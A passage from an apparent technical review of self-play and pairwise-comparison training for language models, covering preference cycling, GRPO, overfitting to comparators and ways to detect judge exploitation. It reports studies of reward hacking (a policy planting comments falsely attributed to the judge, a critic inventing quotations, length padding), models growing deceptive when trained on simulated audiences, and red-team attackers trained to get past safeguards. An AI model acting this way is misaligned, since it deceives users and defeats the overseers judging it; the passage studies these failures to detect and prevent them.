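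This proximal method removes oscillation, while the moving anchor of Chen and colleagues causes it, even though both pull the policy towards its previous version. The difference comes from the comparators. Chen and colleagues train the new policy in each round against answers from the old one, whereas the proximal method keeps changing the comparators with the policy until the two agree.

The choice of method matters in the illustration with $h = 10$. The table shows how one update with each method changes the distance from equilibrium.

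| Update | Penalty $b = 0.01$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | × 1.07 | × 1.15 |
| Half the comparators from a fixed, even mixture | × 0.95 | × 1.04 |
| Nash-MD at a constant step size | × 1.04 | × 1.15 |
| Extragradient | × 0.77 | × 0.88 |
| Proximal point, solved exactly | × 0.78 | × 0.87 |

Only the last two methods converge without a penalty. The fixed mixture works only together with one.

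The proofs depend on assumptions that language models don't meet. Zhou and colleagues assume the trainer can adjust the probability of each response separately, and they require a step size of at most $1/(b + 2N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With three responses and $b = 0.01$, the limit is 0.14. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the permitted step is practically zero. The practical version also requires pairs of responses sampled uniformly from all possible ones. Most of those would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sampled from the model at a high temperature instead.

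Tiapkin and colleagues allow the policy's probabilities to depend on shared parameters, as they do in a neural network. They still assume a finite set of responses, batches that grow during training, and gradients that become small only when the policy is nearly optimal. Under these assumptions, they prove that plain self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough. They don't know whether weaker penalties cause instability or whether the requirement comes only from their method of proof. The proximal version converges without requiring a strong penalty.

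Another approach has the players move in turn instead of at the same time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains a leader that answers first and a follower that sees the answer and tries to improve on it. The follower's task is easier than beating an unseen, changing opponent. But if the judge's preferences form a cycle, the follower's repeated revisions go round that cycle, so the cycling happens when the model answers rather than during training.

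### What subtracting the group average does

Many developers train language models with *GRPO*, which samples a group of $K$ responses to each prompt and credits each one with its reward minus the group's average. If each reward depends only on the response itself, subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails when a response's reward depends on its siblings. Each response then affects its siblings' rewards, which changes the average it has to exceed. In expectation, GRPO follows the gradient of the response's own reward minus $1/(K-1)$ times its effect on its siblings' total reward. A response therefore gains credit for lowering its siblings' scores, as a player in a zero-sum tournament would.

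For rewards built from pairs, they split the effect of one response on another into two parts. In the *symmetric* part both siblings receive the same amount, as with a bonus for giving different answers. In the *antisymmetric* part one sibling gains what the other loses, as with a win. Let $f(y)$ be any reward that depends on the response alone, and let $\bar S(y)$ and $\bar A(y)$ be the average symmetric and antisymmetric rewards of $y$ against the policy's own responses. GRPO then trains each response as if its reward were

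$$f(y) + \frac{K-2}{K-1}\,\bar S(y) + \frac{K}{K-1}\,\bar A(y)$$

The gradient of the group's total reward contains $f + 2\bar S$ but no $\bar A$, because wins and losses cancel within the group. The $\bar A$ term is the same sideways push as in the illustration. Gao and colleagues prove that, for groups larger than two, this term prevents the GRPO update from being the gradient of any objective, so there is no single quantity that training steadily increases.

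The test gives the same result for groups of two and for training that doesn't subtract the average. The average win rate among siblings never changes, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. The rotation comes from the comparisons themselves. Subtracting the average only increases the win rate's weight relative to other rewards in the mix, by a factor of $K/(K-1)$.

An update with no objective doesn't have to cycle either. If Bradley–Terry scores describe the judge perfectly, win probabilities still contain a small cyclic part, as in the earlier example with win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%. That is enough to fail Gao and colleagues' test. But the top response has the highest win rate against any policy, so its share grows until training settles on it.

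Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. The goal was for the model's answers to have the same distribution as that country's. Each response received more reward if it was common in the country and less if it duplicated other responses sampled with it. This experiment involves no rotation. The table gives the squared error on new questions after 200 training steps.

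| Training | Two responses per question | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| No group average subtracted | 0.13 | – | – |
| Team-GRPO, the corrected version | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, so GRPO with two responses more than doubled it. Suppose 60% of people in a country choose A and 40% choose B. If both responses are A, they receive the same penalty for duplication, and subtracting their average reward cancels it. If one response is A and the other is B, A earns more. Training therefore never discourages A, and the model learns to choose it every time. *Team-GRPO* fixes this by crediting each response with its effect on the whole group's reward.

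The duplication penalty is symmetric, so this update climbs an objective. Under such a reward, the policy can collapse onto one answer, but it can't cycle. The experiment is evidence that group-dependent rewards can mislead training, but not that they cause cycling.

### From proofs to trained models

The table sorts the evidence by how directly it bears on language models.

| Evidence | Setting | Result |
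|---|---|---|
| Proved | Three responses in a cycle, repeated rounds of IPO | Oscillation when the settings exceed a known limit |
| Proved | Extragradient and proximal updates, finite sets of responses | The last policy converges |
| Simulated | The IPO formula on four-response tables built from human scores | Oscillation on cyclic tables |
| Simulated | Networks trained on artificial preference games | Uneven progress |
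| Observed, but not in a language model | Simulated walking robot under a cyclic rule | Full circles |
| Observed in trained language models | Summaries, chat, safety prompts and opinion questions | Higher win rates or collapse, with no reported cycling |

For the simulations with human scores, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses, they chose one quality at random and turned the difference in ratings into a probability of winning. This gave 118 cyclic tables of win probabilities and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table. On the cyclic tables, average oscillation grew with the step size and with how far the anchor followed the policy.

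These runs didn't train a language model, and the cycles were partly a product of the method. Judging one pair on helpfulness and the next on brevity can create a cycle even if every rating is consistent. A judge that changes its criteria from pair to pair would have the same effect, but the simulation doesn't measure how often real judges do this. The small number of cyclic tables suggests that collapse is a more common risk than cycling.

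Tiapkin and colleagues trained policies on artificial games with known cyclic preferences. The proximal method did best. Exploitability went up and down during training for every baseline, including the extragradient method. Rotation around an equilibrium could cause these fluctuations, but so could noisy gradients or interference between prompts.

Swamy and colleagues found the clearest rotation when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic rule for comparing runs. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, the run that ended further from the centre won. The equilibrium is to finish anywhere on the outer circle with equal probability. During training, the robot's finishing point moved repeatedly around the circle. The average over training resembled the equilibrium, but each individual policy favoured one direction. A neural network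 can therefore cycle when the judge's rule is designed to be strongly cyclic.

Experiments with language models mostly compare finished policies. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had another model, PaLM 2, judge every pair of finished policies. The Nash-MD policy that blended in the least of the anchor beat every other policy, and it won 59% of its comparisons with the ordinary self-play policy. A policy trained only to beat the anchor did so 94% of the time but beat the self-play policy only 21% of the time.

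The results contain a cycle. A policy averaged over training beat one trained on a reward model, which beat the self-play policy, which beat the averaged one. Each winner took about 51% of the comparisons, which is so close to 50% that the cycle could easily be noise. In the illustration, a penalty of 0.01 would make a real cycle that weak die out.

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small open model, with several methods. The extragradient version beat the anchor 77% of the time, compared with about 72% for ordinary self-play. They describe their judge as non-transitive because MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the anchor but beat Nash-MD when the two were compared directly. These results don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the anchor. Tiapkin and colleagues trained the larger Gemma 3, and their proximal method beat ordinary self-play in 56% of comparisons.

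Reduced rotation could explain these gains, but so could other features of the new methods. An extragradient update takes twice the computation of an ordinary one, and a second anchor also limits drift and noise. The results in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* are also hard to attribute to reduced cycling. Its method trains the policy on the ranking part of the preferences first and then phases in the cyclic part. The paper reports that the resulting model beat the baselines, winning up to 44.75% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after a correction for answer length. None of these final scores shows whether any of the models had been cycling.

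### How to detect a cycle

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so that they could read the whole policy from the model's output probabilities. In all 12 runs for which their formula predicted an end point, the trained policy finished very close to it, so simple game mathematics can accurately describe a 9-billion-parameter model in a small enough task. A controlled test for cycling would be fairly inexpensive. It would train the same model on a reward in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and check whether the model's probabilities rotate at the predicted speed and whether a stronger penalty stops the rotation.

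With a real judge, researchers would need to save the policy at regular intervals and compare every pair of saved versions on new prompts, as in a CIAO plot, where a regular cycle appears as diagonal bands. They should also track the share of answers in each recognisable style, such as detailed or friendly. In a cycle, the styles would rise and fall in a repeating order that matches the judge's preferences. A control run with random rewards would help rule out drift, which produced misleading patterns in Cartlidge and Bullock's experiments.

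Weaker cycles take more comparisons to detect. About 100 independent comparisons are enough to tell a 60:40 preference from an even one with roughly 95% confidence, but a 52:48 preference needs about 2,500. Twenty saved versions make 190 pairs, so testing them all for the weaker cycle would take 475,000 comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders would double that.

The run also has to be long enough to reveal a cycle. When steps are small, one lap in the illustration takes about $109/h$ updates, or roughly 1,100 with $h = 0.1$. Gao and colleagues' opinion-matching runs lasted only 200 updates. If a run stops after a quarter of a lap, the policy has moved from one style towards another that beats it, which looks the same as ordinary improvement.

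## When the win rate rises, is the policy better, or has it found a weakness in its comparators or its judge?

A policy can win more and more of its comparisons without getting better, even if its comparators never change. Suppose a judge prefers answers in style A to answers in style B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The policy starts by using the three styles equally often, and every stored reference is in style B. Its chance of winning is then

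$$\frac{0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3}{3} = 0.5$$

Style A earns the most reward, so the policy comes to use A every time, and its measured win rate rises from 50% to 70%. Its win rate against style C falls from 50% to 30%. It still wins half the time against an even mixture of the three styles, so it is no stronger overall, and its exploitability has risen from 0 to 0.2.

Two other changes could have produced the same rise to 70%. The policy might have learned to write better answers, which would beat both B and C. Or it might have learned a trick, such as padding, that this judge rewards regardless of the other answer. A training log that records only the win rate would look the same in all three cases.

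### Fixed opponents in games and safety training

Games are a good place to look for overfitting to a comparator, because they have no judge to exploit. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. Some policies played against themselves, and others against a fixed model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The table gives win rates at three points in training.

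| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics and other reasoning problems. The gains there from training against a fixed model levelled off below those from self-play, even though only the policy trained against Gemini had appeared to improve by the numbers above. Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

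Liu and colleagues conclude that the other policy had learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play. The win rates alone don't establish this, since any policy that improves will win more often against an opponent that stays the same. The stall in reasoning gains is better evidence. A shortage of useful feedback late in training is unlikely to have caused the stall, because a policy that wins 62.5% of its games still has plenty of wins and losses to learn from. Self-play may have had another advantage, though, because the policy learns from both players' moves.

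Two other results in *SPIRAL* show more directly how much we can miss by looking at only one opponent. Three policies, each trained on one game, played Pig Dice, which none of them had trained on.

| Game used in training | Wins at Pig Dice against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Wins at Pig Dice against the other two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 97.6% | 56.7% |
| Poker | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Negotiation | 98.6% | 1.1% |

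The three policies look equally good against Gemini, but the negotiation policy loses nearly every game against the other two. Once a policy beats an opponent almost every time, further games against that opponent provide very little information about how good the policy is.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and changing opponents in safety training. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A safety classifier determines which role wins. The researchers also trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender, and a defender alone against a fixed set of attacks.

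The attacker trained alone kept a high success rate, but its attacks became less varied. When GPT-4o sorted them into 35 known tactics, 86.3% fell under a single one. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once one tactic reliably beats a frozen defender, the attacker gains nothing by looking for others. The attacker trained alone also became much less likely to preserve the intent of the original request, so some of its wins came from attacks other than those it was supposed to produce.

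The defender trained alone became almost perfect against its training attacks. But on one set of new adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against it 51% of the time, compared with 74% for the original 14-billion-parameter model and 27% for the self-play defender. So some of what the lone defender had learned carried over to new attacks, but much less than you would expect from its training results.

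How much self-play helped depended on what else the defenders trained on and which attacks were used to test them. When both defenders also trained on ordinary conversations, the success rates on the same prompts were 50% and 37%, and on another set of attacks there was no real difference. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage.

### How strong should a stored reference be?

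When a policy writes answers, the strength of the reference affects both how much the policy can learn and what its win rate means. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long articles by rewarding them for matching or beating a stored article. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against several fixed sets of references and scored the results on WritingBench, a benchmark that uses a different judge.

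| References used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| Written by the starting policy | 86.80 |
| Written by Qwen-Plus, a stronger model | 86.98 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available article for each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the best articles left the model worse than no training. Lei and colleagues explain that the policy rarely won early on, which made learning unstable. When the policy trained against its own articles, it soon beat them nearly every time, and the reward no longer separated good answers from better ones. Even so, these weak references gave almost as good a result as those from Qwen-Plus, and the difference of 0.18 is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations.

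A policy with a low win rate against strong references can be better than one with a high win rate against weak references. Win rates can be used to compare two training runs only if both final policies play the same opponents.

In their full method, Lei and colleagues gave each prompt a series of references ordered from weakest to strongest. Whenever the policy beat a reference, the next one replaced it. The win rate is then a poor measure of progress, since each win makes the next comparison harder. The policy's position in the series isn't reliable either, because one win is enough to move up. A policy that beats a reference only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one win in five attempts, so it can move up without improving.

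The judge's position bias also changes which win rate indicates equal quality. Qwen-Plus, the judge during training, tends to favour whichever article it reads first, and Lei and colleagues always put the policy's article second to make winning harder. A policy exactly as good as its reference would therefore win less than half the time.

### A flaw in the judge affects every comparison

Overfitting to references shows up when the references change. A flaw in the judge may not, because it affects every comparison that the judge makes. Suppose that the judge's log-odds of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ are

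$$\log \frac{\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')}{1-\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')} = s(y) - s(y') + b\,[\ell(y) - \ell(y')]$$

Here $s$ is the quality of an answer, $\ell$ is its length and $b$ is the strength of the judge's bias towards long answers. Padding an answer adds the same amount to its log-odds of winning whatever the other answer is. Padding that raises the win rate from 50% to 70% adds about 0.85. The same padding raises the win rate from 30% to 50% against a stronger reference, and from 10% to 21% against a much stronger one.

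Padding therefore raises the win rate against a pool of a hundred references just as it does against one. Adding comparators would help only if it changed how the judge reads the answers. For example, a short, complete comparator might make the padding in the policy's answer more obvious.

This failure can occur even when preferences are transitive. The judge in the formula ranks all answers consistently, but its ranking is partly wrong. If the policy already pads its answers to the length limit and their quality can't improve, a trained exploiter can't beat it under the same judge. The policy's exploitability is then zero, although a reader would prefer shorter answers.

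The same limit applies to guarantees about equilibria. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a Self-RedTeam defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. In the theorem, "safe" means that the reward model scores the response at least as highly as a plain refusal, so a harmful response can count as safe if the reward model overlooks the harm.

Automatic benchmarks have the same weakness. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a model can reach top win rates on them by giving every prompt the same unrelated response.

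### Does comparing answers make a judge harder to exploit?

Researchers often hope that a rising win rate means a better policy, but the experimental evidence is mixed. The policy may instead be exploiting its comparators or its judge. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through flaws in how the reward works.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a chatbot to be an empathetic companion. One of their reward models, WorldPM, scores each answer. They had fine-tuned it on pairs in which the better answer was usually longer, and it learned to favour length. When they trained the policy on the raw scores, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples, with a sudden rise in both reward and length. When they changed the reward to WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the answer was better than a stored one, the same thing happened after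 about 4,000 samples.

The delay in reward hacking may have little to do with the stored answer. The change added that answer as a reference, but it also replaced a raw score with a probability, which can't go above 1. If the probability depends on the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the reference can't change which of two answers to the same prompt earns more, so the overlong answer still has the higher reward. But a policy already far ahead of the reference gains little by raising its score further. Rewarding only a win or a loss removes even that gain, and Zhang and colleagues found that this also delayed reward hacking.

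Their results also show that a judge's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation during training. WorldPM chose the preferred answer 98% of the time. A judge that reasoned before comparing an answer with the reference scored 93%, on a stricter test that required the right choice whichever answer came first. Yet the policy trained with the second judge improved steadily, without the sudden jump in reward. The test set contains ordinary answers, but training pushes the policy toward unusual ones that the judge overrates.

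In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in models that generate images. One of their scoring models overrated dark pictures, and another overrated oversaturated ones. When the image generator trained on these scores, its pictures became darker or more oversaturated while the scores kept rising. The researchers then generated eight images per prompt, had a judge compare every pair, and used each image's win rate as its reward, which largely prevented the problem.

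That comparison changed the judge as well as the form of the reward. As a control, Wang and colleagues kept one of the original scoring models and converted its scores into win rates, so that an image beat every sibling with a lower score. The table gives results on UniGenBench, their test of how well an image matches its prompt.

| Reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 |
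| Raw scores from UnifiedReward | 63.62 |
| The same scores, converted into win rates | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a judge that compares pairs | 69.46 |

Converting the scores noticeably reduced the drift towards dark pictures, so the form of the reward matters. But it added only 0.7 points to the benchmark score, and the other five points came with the new judge.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to how GRPO adjusts rewards. It subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight similar images get nearly identical scores, the division turns tiny differences into large ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because win rates also exaggerate tiny differences by counting an image that scores 0.001 higher than another as an outright winner.

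Outliers may matter more. When eight images are ranked by win rate, the best is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, however large its lead. With raw scores, an image far ahead of the rest can be as much as 2.6 above. Win rates therefore limit how much the generator can gain from a single image that the judge greatly overrates.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, and the benchmark score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This is good evidence that the method tolerates random mistakes, but not that it would resist a consistent bias.

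### A case where pairs were easier to exploit

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in an early experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge.) Their policy solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

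The ordinary judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was right. The pairwise judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. Reward hacking set in faster with the pairwise judge, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to accept a wrong one.

If the policy solves 70% of problems and its attempts are independent, two attempts at the same problem are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. So in 58% of pairs, a judge comparing the two has to choose on some basis other than correctness, such as confidence or presentation. The real share is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A judge that grades each solution separately can accept both when they are right and reject both when they are wrong.

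The conflict between these results is smaller than it looks, because the experiments replaced different things.

| Experiment | What the policy had to beat | What the comparison replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo-N1, with WorldPM | A stored answer | A raw score | Later reward hacking |
| Pref-GRPO, control version | Seven sibling images | A raw score | Less drift |
| DeepMind's mathematics test | One sibling solution | Repeated yes-or-no verdicts on correctness | Faster reward hacking |

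In the first two rows, the comparison replaced a raw score that kept rewarding the policy for more extreme outputs. The mathematics judge already used a limited scale and a question with a definite answer, and the comparison replaced that question with a vaguer one. This pattern fits all three results, but no experiment has tested it by changing one feature at a time.

The DeepMind result is also preliminary. Kenton and colleagues matched the number of judgments in the two versions, but they did not hold out problems for validation or examine the pairwise solutions in detail. In *Writing-RL*, where there is no correct answer to check, comparing articles with references led to a WritingBench score of 86.98, compared with 84.50 for grading each article alone.

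### Giving the judge a critic

The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's question the same but gave the judge more to read. One copy of the policy, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another, called Bob, wrote a short critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Bob isn't a comparator, since his reward depends on finding something wrong with Alice's answer, not on how an answer of his own compares with it.

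Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. She inserted comments falsely attributed to the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, these comments did not take over, and the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. The table gives each method's highest accuracy on problems held out from training.

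| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without correct answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

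Part of that stability may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so she had fewer chances to find the judge's flaws. Slower training alone wouldn't explain why her peak accuracy was higher. In early tests, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice brought no improvement, which suggests that the critic's ability to adapt matters.

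The critic can exploit the judge too. With no limit on length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. A rebuttal from Alice then helped the judge. Adding a critic therefore gives one player a reason to expose the other's tricks, but the judge keeps its flaw, and the approach works only while neither player has a much easier way to fool the judge.

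Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycles. But the matched versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

### Winning over a simulated audience

When the judge stands in for customers or voters, exploiting it can mean deceiving them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception increased even though the models were told to be truthful.

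These are relative increases, so the last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled but could still be uncommon. The results are good evidence that training for approval can make a model less honest even when it is told to be honest. They are weaker evidence that the deception won the audience over. Training might have made the messages more vivid and specific, and the vividness might have won the votes, with the invented details only a side effect. Showing the same audience an honest and a deceptive version of one message, equally well written, would separate the effect of deception from that of vividness.

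A simulated audience may also be easier to fool than a real one, or fooled by different things. Real customers can discover that a product doesn't match its description and stop buying from the seller. If a simulation ends when the customer chooses, the model never loses later sales because its description was wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a rising win rate predicts a different result when the comparators or the judge change. The table assumes that the new comparators don't share the old ones' weaknesses and the new judge doesn't share the old one's flaws.

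| Check | The policy is better | It overfitted to its comparators | It exploits its judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparators, same judge | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or reverses | The gain remains |
| Same comparators, new judge | The gain remains | The gain mostly remains | The gain shrinks or reverses |
| Ground truth, such as known correct answers | Results improve | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement, or a decline |

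Every check needs a result for the starting policy as well. A win rate of 60% against new comparators could be an improvement from 50% or a decline from 65%.

New comparators should differ from the training ones in style as well as in strength. In the opening example, the policy would still seem to have improved if it were tested on more references in style B, but references in style C would show that the gain is false. The most demanding comparator is one trained specifically to beat the policy. Reporting results for each comparator separately also helps, because an average can hide a large loss to one of them.

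The Self-RedTeam results show how much the choice of opponent matters. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training cut the success rate of one automated attack from 22% to 11%. The success rate of a stronger attack, which plans over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. Testing with only the first attack would have made the defender look much safer than it was.

Testing a policy on new prompts can't replace testing it with new comparators or a new judge. In the mathematics experiments, policies trained with the language model judge earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on familiar ones, while the gap was much larger for the policy trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling a judge work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A policy that has learned such tricks can therefore do well on new prompts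 more easily than one that has learned a real skill.

A new judge is most informative if it comes from a different family of models and has different instructions. Lei and colleagues scored their writing models with judges they had not used in training. When they repeated the training with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average score on three benchmarks hardly changed, from 84.49 to 84.30. In a separate test on 100 prompts, people preferred the trained models' articles more often than those of the best competing models. These results make it unlikely that the gains depended on a quirk of the original judge. The human comparison is the stronger evidence, because a new judge could share a flaw common to many language models, such as a bias toward long answers.

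Liu, Jiang and colleagues made similar checks and found that their defenders also improved when other models scored the attacks, and on tests that came with their own labels of which requests were harmful. The labels help because a flaw in the training classifier can't change them.

Ground truth is the best check where it exists, as long as it stays out of training. It can also show when the judge begins to fail. Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts all match the truth and about 0 when they are no better than guessing. Plain accuracy can mislead because, if the policy solves 73% of problems, a judge that approves everything is 73% accurate even though it doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. A rising reward with a falling coefficient is a clear sign of reward hacking.

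Essays and conversations have no answer key, but testers can still check parts of them. They can check factual claims, count the instructions that an answer follows, or ask the policy to summarise a document whose contents they know. These checks cover only part of what makes writing good, so a policy could pass them all and still write badly. Blind comparisons by people can cover more, though people have their own biases.

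More than one explanation can be true at once, and the checks can give a rough idea of how much each contributes. Suppose a policy's win rate against its training references rises from 50% to 70%. Against new comparators, with the same judge, it rises from 50% to 62%. When a new judge scores those same pairs, it rises from 50% to 56%. About 8 of the 20 points then depended on the old references and another 6 on the old judge. The last 6 could come from a real improvement or from a flaw that both judges share, and telling which would require ground truth or careful human readers.

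## Which ways of managing a comparator pool help?

A developer whose policy cycles, overfits or exploits its judge can change six things: what enters the comparator pool, what leaves it, how the trainer samples from it, how often new references replace old ones, whether to train exploiters, and when to update the judge. Most experiments that isolated one of these choices used games. Language model experiments are fewer, and several changed more than one thing at once.

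### What enters the pool

A wider pool mainly guards against overfitting, because training doesn't reward a policy for keeping an ability that no comparator tests. The clearest evidence comes from games. In drone racing, for example, drones handled crowded courses better after training against outside opponents.

For a language model, the narrowest pool is one stored answer per prompt. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) compares this with a wider pool. Its models learned to revise their answers while writing them, and were rewarded for revising based on how the result compared with several stored answers. The paper reports that averaging over several answers gave a steadier signal than using one, because the quality of any single answer depends partly on chance. A steadier signal doesn't guarantee less overfitting, though, because stored answers that all come from one model may share a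 weakness that the policy can exploit.

Variety can matter more than strength, at least when comparisons are used to find faults in a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward function by collecting preferences between a trained policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. In simulated tasks such as managing a pandemic, a reference policy with random weights worked about as well as the usual one. The paper concludes that a reference policy needs to cover the right range of situations and actions, and that its performance matters little. This doesn't carry over directly to comparison rewards, because a writing policy would beat random text every time and so learn nothing from it.

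### One opponent or several?

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, trained a language model against several of its past versions at once. They started from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and ran three rounds. In each round the policy wrote pairs of answers, a reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and the policy trained on the results. If $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, training pushes this quantity towards a fixed positive target:

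$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_j \lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)}$$

Here $\pi_{t-j}$ is the policy from $j$ rounds earlier and $\lambda_j$ is its weight. The policy has to favour the winner more strongly than a weighted average of its past versions did.

The table compares the finished models on three benchmarks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The first two columns are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10.

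| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| SimPO (no opponent) | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| DPO (the anchor) | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO (the latest policy) | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO (the latest policy and the anchor) | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer, past policies | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

The multiplayer version led INPO, the best of the others, by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 4.2 on Arena-Hard. Over three runs with each of three judges, its AlpacaEval lead was 1.0 points with GPT-5-mini, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with an older version of GPT-4. With GPT-5-mini, scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs. One would expect so small a spread from judging the same finished models again, and separate training runs would probably vary more.

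The differences were smaller on academic tests. The multiplayer model averaged 71.1 on seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, compared with 70.3 for INPO. It was also the only model in the table to score above zero on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, but it solved just one of the 30 problems (3.33%).

Adding opponents raised the AlpacaEval score from 53.3 with none to 54.3 with one and 57.3 with two, but a third raised it only to 57.4.

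These results are weaker evidence for a varied comparator pool than they first appear. The current policy writes both answers in every pair, so the judge never compares its answer with an opponent's. The past policies only set the baseline from which training measures a change in preference, so they act more like anchors than comparators. The labels also come from a reward model that gives each answer a single score, so the preferences can't form a cycle, and the gain didn't come from handling intransitive preferences better.

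The contrast with two-player methods is also unclear. Wu and colleagues classify INPO as a three-player method because it uses both the latest policy and the anchor. They searched over several weights for the past policies and over other settings, but ran INPO with its published settings. Better weights and more tuning could explain part of the lead.

A longer memory could still slow cycling if the judge's preferences were cyclic. In the earlier illustration with three styles of answer, a step size of 5 and no penalty multiplied the distance from equilibrium by 1.041 at each update. Starting each update from an equal blend of the last two policies, instead of the latest one alone, lowers that factor to 1.006, so the policy still spirals outward but much more slowly.

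Wu and colleagues also tried a version with three different reward models. They trained one policy with each reward model, using the other two policies as opponents. Going from two players to three raised AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, depending on the reward model. This setup requires training three policies, and the convergence guarantee for the single-judge version no longer applies.

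### What should leave the pool

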